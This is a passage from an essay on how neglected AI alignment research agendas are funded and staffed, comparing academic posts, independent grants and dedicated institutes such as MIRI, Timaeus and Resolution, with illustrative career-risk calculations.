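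If nobody takes students, however, the agenda ends when the professors retire. A three-person agenda needs about one recruit every three years, which its professors could supply by training one student at a time between them. That student's career would suffer, but the agenda would survive. A second and third student would mostly add output, which a funder can compare with what an engineer or another professor would add.

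### The debate about academia in alignment

Alignment researchers have long argued on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about whether their work belongs in universities. Sceptics say academics may reshape a strange problem to resemble a familiar one because they need papers that reviewers in an established field will accept. Academics also lose time to teaching and grant applications, and journals publish more slowly than forums.

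Supporters reply that universities offer more security than most alignment organisations can. They also value academic rigour. To get a paper past reviewers, a researcher has to turn a vague idea into definitions and proofs that strangers can check, and a university has many people with the knowledge to check them. This is an advantage for a tiny agenda, even if those people can't judge whether the theorems matter for alignment.

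The two sides are often describing different stages of a career. Publishing incentives are strongest before tenure, and job security comes only with it. Much of the sceptics' complaint therefore doesn't apply to a professor who already has tenure, but a student who hopes to get it would first face years of those incentives. In Tripodi and colleagues' sample, 85 per cent of academics received tenure between 6 and 14 years after their doctorates. On that timetable, someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 and goes on to get tenure would receive it between 2037 and 2045.

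One advocate of academia on the forums accepted a horizon of five to ten years for someone about to start a tenure-track job, and ten to fifteen for someone who hadn't started a doctorate. If the Metaculus forecast of 2032 for the first general AI system is roughly right, most students advised to get tenure before working on agent foundations would never do that work. The case for tenure is much stronger when a field recruits people who already have it.

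In 2020 Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, estimated that academics were already contributing a lot to AI safety, even after he heavily discounted their work for relevance, because so many of them worked on related problems. His argument usefully corrected the idea that a small community of specialists was doing nearly everything.

Leech's estimate is now mostly of historical interest. He made it before ChatGPT, when alignment teams at AI companies were far smaller. He was also adding up the safety value of ordinary academic research, much of which was popular in its own field. A thousand professors working on the reliability of image classifiers could contribute a great deal to safety without any of them working on an unfashionable alignment agenda.

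### Daniel Murfet's move

Murfet, who supervised Carroll's thesis, took up an unusual agenda as an academic and then left academia to pursue it. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a short MATS profile, he says he was until recently a professional mathematician at the University of Melbourne. He worked there on algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and some mathematical physics before turning to statistical learning theory. He left in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

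He had started well before that. Timaeus named him as research director when it announced its launch in 2023, while he was still at Melbourne. It also hoped to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at the university. So he was able to supervise students in singular learning theory and help lead an organisation devoted to it while holding a university post.

Whether Murfet gave up a permanent post is unconfirmed, and he doesn't say in his own account. The University of Melbourne's mathematics school does have permanent posts. *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer in Statistical Data Science*, a job advertisement, describes the position as continuing. *Tenure Track-Tenured Position at the University of Melbourne*, a 2024 mailing-list notice for another job in the school, compares a senior lecturer to a tenured assistant professor. Neither shows whether Murfet's own post was permanent.

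The answer affects what we can learn from the move. If the post was permanent, at least one mathematician valued working at an institute more than lifelong security. If it was fixed-term, he gave up much less. In either case he was better placed than most to take the risk. His University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Daniel Murfet*, lists papers in established pure mathematics journals that a future employer could judge without knowing anything about alignment.

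Murfet's move also doesn't show that the university discouraged his work. His profile describes what he left to do but doesn't mention anything he disliked about academia. He may have wanted more time for research or closer colleagues, or thought the problem too urgent to combine with teaching.

Singular learning theory is also not a typical neglected agenda, because it has an institute that could offer Murfet a job. A professor who works on agent foundations has fewer places to go now that MIRI has wound down its technical research. Such a professor might stay at a university for lack of an alternative, and would then look more committed to academia than Murfet was.

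Murfet's move disadvantages the next generation of researchers, even if it was good for the research. Independent institutes can employ people who already know a subject, but they rarely award doctorates. Unless he continues to supervise students through a university, newcomers who want a degree in singular learning theory have one fewer potential supervisor.

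## Independent researchers and mathematicians

A researcher who can't get a university post, or doesn't want one, can work on a neglected agenda alone and live on grants. John Wentworth described this way of working in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, set his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he typically had a decision in about a month.

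The application took only a day because most of the work came before it. Wentworth advised newcomers to read what others had tried, decide which problems mattered most and how to attack them, and explain their reasoning in posts on LessWrong. He also passed on advice from Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), then the main source of such grants. A few applicants succeeded by clearly showing in the application that they understood the alignment problem and had a serious plan. Others had a reference from someone the managers trusted, or had published something online that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to need the online writing.

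Adam Gleave, another of the fund's managers, reported a $60,000 grant for a year of independent alignment research by Adam Shimi, who was moving from theoretical computer science into AI. Anyone who wanted to continue after a grant ended had to find more money. The odds of getting a grant were fairly good. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, put the fund's acceptance rate at 37.4 per cent over the previous 16 months, though this covers every kind of project.

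### What funders offer individuals now

In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund still listed independent researchers among the people it frequently funded. In 2026 its managers decided to close it because they had other work to do and many more funders had entered the field since the fund began in 2017. EA Funds, which housed the fund, counts more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total and about $43,000 on average.

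EA Funds has replaced its old fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million to start with and expects most grants to be below $150,000. Individuals can apply at any time, but the fund's main purpose is to help people start organisations, because EA Funds expects a great deal of new philanthropic money and thinks there are too few organisations to spend it. A theorist who wants a third year on a twenty-year-old agenda may not fit that purpose. However, EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and says it will tolerate failure, which is the right attitude for anyone funding a neglected agenda. It's too early to know how the fund will choose its grants. Giving What We Can tells donors in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one.

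Habryka has launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow. He expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Individuals can apply, and the form has only four required sections. No funder can veto a grant that another wants to make, so an unfashionable agenda needs only one willing funder rather than a committee's agreement. The evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who already know agent foundations well.

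The wait can be much longer than Wentworth's. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October. Someone who applied a day late would hear in about January 2027, and funders then have two months to pay. If she lives on $4,000 a month, she could spend $28,000 of her savings before any money arrives. Funders can shorten the wait by giving trusted people a budget for immediate grants.

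Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder, and aims to review applications from individuals within six weeks. Its *Career development and transition funding* pays for study, career exploration and other one-off steps, which may include a professor's sabbatical, but isn't meant to support someone's research indefinitely. One of its examples of a suitable applicant is a recent physics PhD who spends six months learning machine learning and working on interpretability, one of the field's most crowded agendas. Wentworth also wanted to recruit physicists, but hoped to keep them away from the existing field's incentives.

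General small-grant programmes are hard to get into. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports funding 42 of 654 applications, about 6 per cent. The organisers rejected some good ideas because they couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, a common problem for illegible work.

Alignment has more funding than it did in 2021, but someone who wants to continue theoretical research alone may not find it easier to get. Wentworth could direct people to one fund that complained of having too few good projects. Independent researchers now have more places to apply, but much of the money is for people who are changing careers or founding something.

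### Whether a confused field needs independent people

Wentworth thought alignment suited independent researchers because nobody yet knew how to frame its problems. He believed the existing approaches probably weren't enough, so the field needed people to propose new ones. He thought they would do this best if they weren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers or established organisations.

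This is plausible, since an employee whose job is to improve one approach is badly placed to conclude that it won't work. Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy both received individual grants while developing unusual agendas. But theirs are the agendas that attracted attention, and nobody has counted the people who spent a year's grant on a new framing that produced no useful results. Wentworth also quotes Shimi's remark that most people who try a direction "no one else has tried" choose the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried.

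His remedy was to use knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. He himself had drawn on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. If he's right, originality depends mainly on what a researcher knows, and having no boss only makes that knowledge easier to use.

Wentworth's argument is also more persuasive for some agendas than others. Researchers who study language models now share many methods, such as fine-tuning a model and testing how it behaves, so they can judge one another's experiments. The argument is stronger for agent foundations, which still has no settled methods, but even there it supports people who found agendas more than people who keep existing ones going. Someone who took over the learning-theoretic agenda from Kosoy, for example, would build heavily on existing work and would want independence mainly so that nobody could make her stop.

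Grants are poor protection against that. A grantmaker can't direct her daily work, as an employer could, but can decline to fund another year. If she has an 80 per cent chance of renewing a one-year grant each time, her chance of five unbroken years of funding is 41 per cent, and her chance of ten is 13 per cent.

She also has to apply for renewal long before her one-year grant ends. Lightcone Commons' deadlines are three months apart, and money can arrive four months after a deadline, so if she can't afford a gap in funding, she has to apply between the fifth and eighth months. She may have spent the months before that discovering that her main definition was wrong. That could be excellent progress, but a small theorem would look better on the application, which gives her an incentive to prove one.

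Grantmakers may also be hard to persuade because they lack experience in the researcher's area. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure wrote that grantmakers rarely know an area deeply without many years of experience in it, so they find it hard to become convinced of promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status". The fund had tried to avoid this by relying on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations.

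Those people weren't free to fund whatever they liked either. The manager explained that unusual grants, including some to individuals, created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund, and admitted letting the charity's practical needs affect which grants to consider. An independent researcher with no employer may therefore still lose funding because of constraints on the charity behind a fund.

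### Who can afford to be independent

Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later. He thought that someone with his background who already knew they wanted to work on alignment could go from quitting to a first grant in a few months. Even a few months without pay would rule out many people with debts or dependants.

In a forum discussion several years ago, one critic listed the filters other than savings as very strong motivation, the ability to work alone for a long time and the ability to turn ideas into papers. The critic thought these criteria were fairly arbitrary and that talented people would fail them, because some would have to give up too much to build up savings and some would become depressed working alone on a threat to humanity. A defender of the advice under discussion replied that the field had to filter people this way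 because it had too few mentors.

Together, the filters exclude more people than any one of them does alone. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a quarter of capable mathematicians have enough savings, a third of those can bear the isolation, and half of the remainder write well enough to persuade a grantmaker, only one in 24 would get through. Savings and tolerance for isolation have little to do with whether someone can prove theorems.

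The ability to write is a more defensible requirement. Wentworth compared alignment to optics before Newton. According to the historian Thomas Kuhn, each author in that period had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and wrote partly to answer rival schools. Someone who works with unfamiliar concepts has to explain them before anyone else can use them. But a shy mathematician with poor English may work well on an agenda and still explain it badly to a grantmaker.

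Wentworth warned that useful connections take longer to form outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Lightcone Commons accepts applications from any country, but Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money to India or Russia. Both countries have many mathematicians, so this obstacle could seriously hurt a theoretical agenda.

Independence suits some people well because they would have little to give up. Wentworth pointed out that adjunct professors, who often teach on short contracts for low pay, could probably earn more from alignment grants, and so could postgraduates. Physics postdocs with poor job prospects would also have little to lose.

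Many independent researchers didn't choose to be independent. In early 2023, one alignment researcher complained on a forum that independence had become the default for people who wanted to stay in the field but couldn't find a full-time post. Training programmes were producing more people than organisations could employ, and the surplus has probably grown, given the number of people finishing fellowships in 2026. Independence is therefore weak evidence of commitment to an unusual agenda. Someone waiting for a job at an AI company has good reason to spend her grant on work the company will recognise.

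The same researcher thought independence was bad for a junior's career. A mediocre PhD at least comes with a title, but a few years of independent research with little output won't look good on a CV. The researcher also doubted that people could become good senior researchers without working alongside experienced ones. Another participant, who had been working independently for some months, found it hard to know whether to stick with an idea or move on.

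Others replied that work without settled methods is easier to do alone than other research. They accepted that most people who tried it would produce nothing useful, but thought a few important successes could make up for the rest. That may be true for the field, but the people who produce nothing bear most of the losses, while others would share the benefit of any success.

A shared office can relieve the isolation. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes hubs in San Francisco and Berlin whose value comes partly from collaboration between the people there. But a shared office doesn't provide a mentor, and a researcher may be the only person in the building who works on agent foundations.

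### Why mathematicians are better placed

Mathematicians don't need some of the things that independent researchers lack. They can work without a computing cluster, so a grant can go almost entirely towards living costs. They can also check a proof without knowing whether its author is a professor, which gives an unknown researcher a way to show that she is competent, even to people who doubt her agenda.

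ARIA, the British research agency, has funded two independent mathematicians, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, to work on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists their projects among 22 theoretical ones within a £59 million programme on using AI to model and verify critical systems. Most of the 22 belong to academics at universities such as Oxford and Edinburgh. The two cases show that a large public funder will sometimes pay mathematicians without a post, but not that they compete on equal terms.

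Mathematics can also be a hedge against career loss. If an experimental agenda fails, its unfinished experiments may interest nobody. A theorem about learning remains a theorem about learning, and mathematicians may value it even if alignment researchers don't. Let *m* be the chance that a researcher without recognised results in alignment earns enough credit in mathematics to avoid the loss. The earlier formula for career cost becomes:

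career cost = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *m*) × *D*

For the postdoc in the earlier example, *q* was 10 per cent and *D* was $200,000. If *m* is 30 per cent, her career cost falls from $180,000 to $126,000.

A mathematician working on an unfashionable alignment agenda can keep an academic career as a fallback, but doing so takes work. Academic mathematicians are unlikely to give much credit for forum posts, so she has to write papers that their journals will accept. She also has to prove something they care about, which may not be what the agenda needs. If she always chooses the theorem with the larger audience, she'll protect her career but slowly leave the agenda. And if AI systems make correct proofs plentiful, she may get less credit for a proof than she would today.

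### When a correct proof doesn't help

There is a good case for trying to make alignment more mathematical. Petillo observes in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that anyone can join a philosophical discussion of what it means to have goals, but its questions are too imprecise to answer. A theorem about goals requires a definition of a goal, which other people can then criticise.

However, a proof can be correct but irrelevant. Suppose someone proves that an AI system will learn what its user wants, provided that it never makes an irreversible mistake while learning. A referee can confirm that the conclusion follows. But if real systems make irreversible mistakes, we can infer very little about them from the theorem.

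Kosoy aims to prove that methods of aligning AI work "under clear, well-defined assumptions". Her current topics include how an agent should deal with traps, her term for dangerous irreversible events. She also studies how learning algorithms exploit the way complicated patterns are made up of simpler ones, which she thinks may explain why deep learning works as well as it does on new data.

If it does, experimenters could compare the theory with real networks, and the results could count against the agenda. But Kosoy also allows that the theory may instead lead to different algorithms with stronger guarantees, so a mismatch with today's networks would not refute the agenda. A funder would need to ask her in advance what result would refute it.

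Funders of mathematical work already ask about relevance. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications and chose 60 projects, some of them in mathematics and learning theory. Its staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, and helped shortlisted applicants explain how their research would make a difference. This process should exclude some irrelevant theorems, though it may also exclude a mathematician who has a good idea but can't yet explain its use.

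### How Kosoy paid for her agenda

The funding history of the learning-theoretic agenda shows how long a mathematician can continue on grants, and how much depends on other people's trust. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) records a $100,000 grant to Kosoy for independent research, more than a quarter of the money in that round. Habryka, who wrote the assessment, admitted that he hadn't been able to fully understand her agenda.

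Habryka based the grant mainly on strongly positive references from researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and elsewhere. Not all of them thought the grantee's research direction was the most promising in alignment, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing. Habryka also knew some of her other research and her detailed criticism of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than any other he made in the round.

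A grantmaker who can't judge an agenda may still support it if he trusts people who can. This worked for Kosoy because she had been contributing to the field for years. A beginner with equally good ideas would have had fewer people to vouch for her. People who can judge these agendas may now be scarcer, since the Future of Humanity Institute has closed and MIRI has wound down its technical research.

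Kosoy later formed a small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), with Alex Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 from five sources in the previous year. If this supported only the two of them, it comes to about $200,000 each, the same as the illustrative cost used earlier for keeping an agenda alive.

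| Source | Recipient | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Kosoy | Closing |
| MIRI | Kosoy | Wound down its technical research in 2024 |
| ARIA | CORAL | Lists the project as closed |
| Donor lottery, in which one winner directs a pooled sum | CORAL | No regular income |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CORAL | Still a possible funder |

ARIA lists seven of its 22 theoretical projects as closed, so the label needn't mean anyone was dissatisfied with Kosoy's work. But the table shows how quickly a researcher's funders can change. Arb Research's survey lists Coefficient Giving and AISI among the agenda's funders, which suggests that new supporters have replaced some of the old ones. Having several funders protected the agenda against the loss of any one of them, but it also meant having to persuade each one.

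Kosoy also needed organisations to handle the money, and even a mathematician who works at home may depend on one for her contract. ARIA's grant went through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. A separate page for donors, *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, describes a project supporting researchers on the agenda under the legal umbrella of an existing charity.

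The Manifund request for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing. That is weak evidence of what funders think of the agenda, because Kosoy may have found the money elsewhere and many large funders don't use the site. The terms are more revealing, because the grant would have paid the recruit for about a year, including training. If newcomers take three years to learn the mathematics, as in the earlier example, the salary would have run out long before the training ended.

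## Dedicated institutes

An institute with several years of funding could have promised Kosoy's recruit a salary until the training ended. The recruit would also have worked with people who already knew the mathematics and could write a reference. An institute founded to study idealised agents has already decided to employ theorists who work on them, while a university department has to be persuaded that such a theorist deserves a post.

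Institutes can also keep paying researchers through bad years. If a theorist's main definition doesn't work, an institute can pay them from the same budget as a colleague who proved a theorem that year, and show funders the theorem when it next asks for money.

### How far pooling reduces the risk

Suppose the postdoc from the earlier examples, who has a 10 per cent chance of recognised results and would lose $200,000 without them, joins an institute where one success is enough to keep everyone employed. If all *n* researchers have the same 10 per cent chance, independently of each other, the chance that they all fail is 0.9^*n*, which shrinks quickly as the institute grows.

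Researchers who share an agenda don't have independent chances of success, because they rely on the same assumptions. Suppose an agenda has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and each researcher has a 50 per cent chance of getting results if it is and no chance if it isn't. Each researcher's overall chance is 10 per cent, but colleagues offer much less protection than they would if the chances were independent.

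| Researchers | Chance of at least one success, independent risks | Career cost per person | Chance of at least one success, shared agenda | Career cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $180,000 | 10% | $180,000 |
| 3 | 27% | $146,000 | 17.5% | $165,000 |
| 10 | 65% | $70,000 | 20% | $160,000 |
| 30 | 96% | $8,000 | 20% | $160,000 |

If an institute's researchers share an agenda, the career cost can't fall below $160,000, however many people the institute hires. Pooling protects the researchers from bad luck with a particular proof, but not from all being wrong.

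An institute could get round this by taking on several agendas. With five unrelated agendas, each with a 20 per cent chance of being sound and plenty of staff, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. If staff can move from failed agendas to successful ones, the career cost falls to about $66,000. This makes the researchers safer but does less for any single agenda, because a director who can move people to agendas that are going well will be tempted to take them off slow ones, and theoretical agendas are usually slow.

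An institute's staff also depend on the same funders. Ten independent researchers with ten different funders are unlikely to lose their incomes in the same month, but ten employees of an institute with one funder could.

### What MIRI provided

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the longest-running test of this arrangement in alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts this history in MIRI's 2024 Mission and Strategy Update.

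MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, but in 2017 it moved its main effort to new alignment projects that needed much more engineering. So even at the institute best known for agent foundations, the agenda was the top priority for only about four years. MIRI kept supporting a small agent foundations team for another seven years, which is longer than most grants to individuals would have lasted.

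The team seems to have used the time well. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team a clear success that had produced a lot of good research, including many ideas that became basic to how people in AI discuss agency. This was a personal opinion from someone with an obvious interest in a favourable view, but the same employee also said that a large, speculative research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

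An unusual drawback of MIRI's support was that for years it kept research private by default, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, writes that he felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive work, which he found hard to connect with any good outcome. There was always an idea that something would happen if the research was good enough, but he never knew what. He also thought secrecy slowed the research a good deal by cutting off feedback.

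Secrecy can also hurt a theorist's career, because she can't show even excellent work to another employer. The institute protects her while she stays, but its secrecy makes it harder for her to leave.

### Why MIRI withdrew

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. He meant the engineering-heavy projects, not agent foundations. Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and kept the agent foundations team at the same size, without trying to expand it.

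Two developments in 2023 then changed MIRI's strategy. Some staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and became more pessimistic about how much time was left. The public and policymakers also took the danger of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Its leaders concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and made policy and communications the priority because they saw an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI as a better hope, though also unlikely.

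Bourgon wrote that MIRI would keep investing in a portfolio that included technical alignment, and Stewart (2024) repeated in the *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI was supporting various technical programmes. The agent foundations team left at the end of June. Neither statement had promised anything to that team in particular, but an employee could reasonably have found them reassuring.

MIRI still had money. According to its end-of-year update for 2024, it spent about $5.6 million that year and expected to finish with $16 million in reserves, enough to fund its growing plans for just over two years. At the illustrative $200,000 per person used earlier, a team of five would have cost $1 million a year, less than a fifth of what MIRI spent in 2024.

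According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, senior leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a different focus, or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal status but had its own restricted funding, before deciding that it made the most sense to part ways. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, wrote in the comments that the leadership didn't have enough combined hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research.

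One reader was surprised, because the point of halting AI progress is to use the extra time, so an institute that wants a halt has a reason to keep alive the research that would fill it. Bensinger answered that MIRI remained open to alignment projects that looked promising enough, including ones that would be useful only after a halt. That is consistent, but it means that MIRI, which had done the most to promote agent foundations, did not find it promising enough.

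Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, had dissented from the general change of direction in January. She argued that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation. Many organisations can write to politicians, but very few could employ a team of agent foundations researchers. But this advantage was a reason to do the research only if the research was worth doing, which her colleagues doubted.

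General-purpose donations had let MIRI support an agenda for years without outside approval. Because the donors left spending decisions to the institute, it could also stop funding the agenda when its judgement changed, and the researchers had no further claim on the money.

### What happened to the researchers

The team members left to continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding. Discussions about the team's future had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs then took more.

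People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research. His main subject was tiling agents, the study of when an AI that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve properties that matter for safety. This is hard because the agent has to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it can't predict in detail.

Demski opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly, so that people who valued his work could fund it without his having to justify it in applications. He didn't expect it to become his main income. A commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to earn a salary. To make $100,000 a year, he would need 167 supporters paying $50 a month, and the entire subject had perhaps eight researchers.

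Others tried to set up a new organisation for the team. One supporter drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the researchers, but after talking to them decided they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. There they could raise their own money and set their own agendas, and funders who disliked MIRI's politics might be more willing to help. The supporter hoped to see an umbrella organisation for individuals first and a more organised team later.

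A new body called the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received only a relatively small amount. One of the people involved reported that the researchers still had no new institutional home and would probably have to apply for funding individually. Sharing an employer had given them some protection when one of them had a bad year, but now each of them carried that risk alone.

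A separate organisation may still have been the right choice. When an institute loses faith in one of its teams, that team is in a weak position and will probably spend its time defending itself, as Demski did. But the timing was bad for the researchers, who lost the old institute before they had a new one.

### Whether the withdrawal was a verdict on the agenda

A researcher whom MIRI had once supported sharply criticised the institute in the comments on Wentworth's 2024 proposal to recruit physicists. The critic respected many of its people and thought they had made important progress, but described it as something of an echo chamber that gave too much weight to its founders' views, was poorly organised, and neglected earlier research out of hubris. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling agent foundations was doomed.

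Another reader fairly asked which earlier research MIRI had neglected, since the charge is hard to assess without examples. A participant in a separate forum discussion gave some support to the claim that MIRI was an echo chamber, observing that its hiring, especially between 2015 and 2017, reliably selected people with a certain philosophical outlook and taste in mathematics. Any institute with one agenda will do this to some extent, because it wants people who find the agenda plausible. They make better colleagues for each other than critics would, but they are also less likely to notice a mistake they all share.

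It's reasonable for an outsider to lower their estimate of the agenda's chances after MIRI's decision. MIRI's leaders knew the agenda well, obviously wanted it to succeed, and could afford to continue, but they gave up. Bensinger's remark that they lacked hope in agent foundations "in particular" also supports a lower estimate.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares also believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. That view is as much a reason to give up on interpretability as on agent foundations, and anyone who rejects it should discount a decision that partly rested on it. MIRI's version of agent foundations also covers only part of the field. One forum participant agreed that the work MIRI used to fund probably wouldn't yield much, but was optimistic about natural abstractions and singular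 learning theory.

People seem to have drawn a cruder inference than this, which shows another way an institute concentrates risk. Hardly anyone notices when one independent researcher gives up on an agenda, but when the best-known institute does, researchers who never worked there find the agenda harder to defend.

### Institutes in 2026

Several organisations now support alignment approaches outside the mainstream, and they have divided the risks in different ways.

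| Organisation | Founder or leaders | Main source of money | Staff | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Daniel Murfet and others | Philanthropic grants | Small team; its leaders joined Resolution in 2026 | Singular learning theory |
| Alignment Research Center | Paul Christiano; now run by Jacob Hilton | Philanthropic grants | Small theory team | Heuristic arguments about what trained networks do |
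| LawZero | Yoshua Bengio | About $30 million in philanthropy at its launch in 2025 | About 15 at launch | Scientist AI |
| AE Studio | Judd Rosenblatt | Income from software clients | A small alignment team in a company of more than 100 | Various neglected approaches |
| Resolution | Geoffrey Irving, with leaders of Timaeus | Coefficient Giving | Aims for 40–80 within two years | A mixture of theory and experiment |

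Timaeus is the clearest case of an institute making an agenda more respectable. When it started in October 2023, its founders didn't know whether anyone could estimate the central quantities of singular learning theory in large networks, or whether the theory's predictions would hold in realistic language models. Timaeus reports that by the end of 2024 a series of papers had confirmed key predictions and the methods worked on models with billions of parameters. In January 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*.

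Timaeus's founders could state the doubts about their agenda in advance and test them on real networks within about a year, an advantage that agent foundations lacks. An institute of theorists can offer the same salaries and colleagues but may never produce a result that changes a funder's mind as quickly.

The Alignment Research Center's theorists look for heuristic arguments, which are less strict than proofs but still explain a network's behavior from its inner workings. One use would be to estimate the chance of a harmful output so rare that ordinary testing would never find it. This work gives them mathematical problems whose answers experimenters can sometimes check.

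The centre's theoretical work has also continued under Hilton since its founder, Christiano, stopped giving it his full attention. Christiano is now a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The handover bodes better for the centre's staff than an agenda that only its inventor understood. MIRI's founders, by contrast, stayed at the institute but changed their minds about its agenda.

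LawZero depends much more on one person, Bengio. He is among the most famous computer scientists alive, which makes it easier to raise money and recruit people for Scientist AI. His fame also keeps the career risk low for his employees. Few leaders of neglected agendas could do this for their staff.

AE Studio, which also ran the 2024 surveys of alignment researchers, uses profits from building software for clients to pay for research that its staff think others have neglected. One project, self-other overlap, aims to make a model less deceptive by training it to represent itself and others more similarly. Because the money comes from clients rather than grantmakers, the alignment team doesn't lose its income when fashions change in alignment, though it could if the company had a bad year or its owners lost interest. Its engineers also have skills that other software companies want.

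This arrangement suits work that takes months better than work that takes decades. A company that tries many neglected ideas will drop most of them. That is a sensible way to explore, but it makes the company unlikely to support someone who wants to spend ten years on agent foundations.

### Resolution

In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, launched the largest attempt so far to put several theoretical agendas in one organisation. He and his co-founders first called it Sequent, but renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a friend's start-up was already using the name (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). The founding team includes two other members of the AI Security Institute's alignment team and the leaders of Timaeus. The launch announcement describes Murfet as having left tenure in pure mathematics, which confirms that he gave up a permanent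 post to join Timaeus. The founders didn't say whether Timaeus would continue separately.

They plan to pursue a portfolio of agendas, any of which could fail, and hope that one success would give them better grounds for confidence than AI companies' experiments can. Their interests include singular learning theory, heuristic arguments, agent foundations and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). A few research directors will report to Irving and have substantial autonomy over research and hiring in their own areas.

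This is close to the five-agenda institute described above, and the founders think the agendas will also help each other. Singular learning theory might show when in training to intervene, while scalable oversight might show what behaviour to aim for. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will have about six exchanges before then, while people in the same building can have that many in a week.

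Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving calls it its largest AI safety grant ever. At the earlier estimate of $2.6 million a year, the $108 million alone would fund the 13 people working on the learning-theoretic agenda and natural abstractions for about 41 years. Resolution, however, will spend much of its money on computing because it hopes to automate a lot of the research.

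Resolution says it pays well above non-profit and academic norms, so joining takes less financial sacrifice. But Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder. Before the launch, the British government employed Irving's part of the founding team, so a philanthropist's change of mind couldn't have ended all the founders' salaries, as it could now. The founders hope to raise money from more sources once they have shown some success.

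Researchers at the same institute also share a reputation. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo wrote that Resolution offered him a senior post in agent foundations and then withdrew it. By his account, its leaders worried that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. This is one side's account, but if it's right, a large institute was willing to pay for work on agent foundations but had to consider his effect on recruitment for every other agenda, which someone giving him a personal grant would have had much less reason to do.

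Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for beginners, particularly if Resolution recruits experienced people whom other organisations need. The founders would like the field to create posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. The smallest agendas could suffer most, because they depend on their few experts to train successors.

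The founders also worry that AI companies push people towards uniformity, drawing those who join to pursue something different into urgent work. Resolution could face similar pressure. Its leaders expect that some deep ideas from agent foundations can be applied to language models, and they have good reason to look for those ideas first because superintelligence may be only a few years away. A researcher who thinks the field still lacks the right definition of an agent may be expected to produce something the institute can use by next year.

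### The Perimeter Institute

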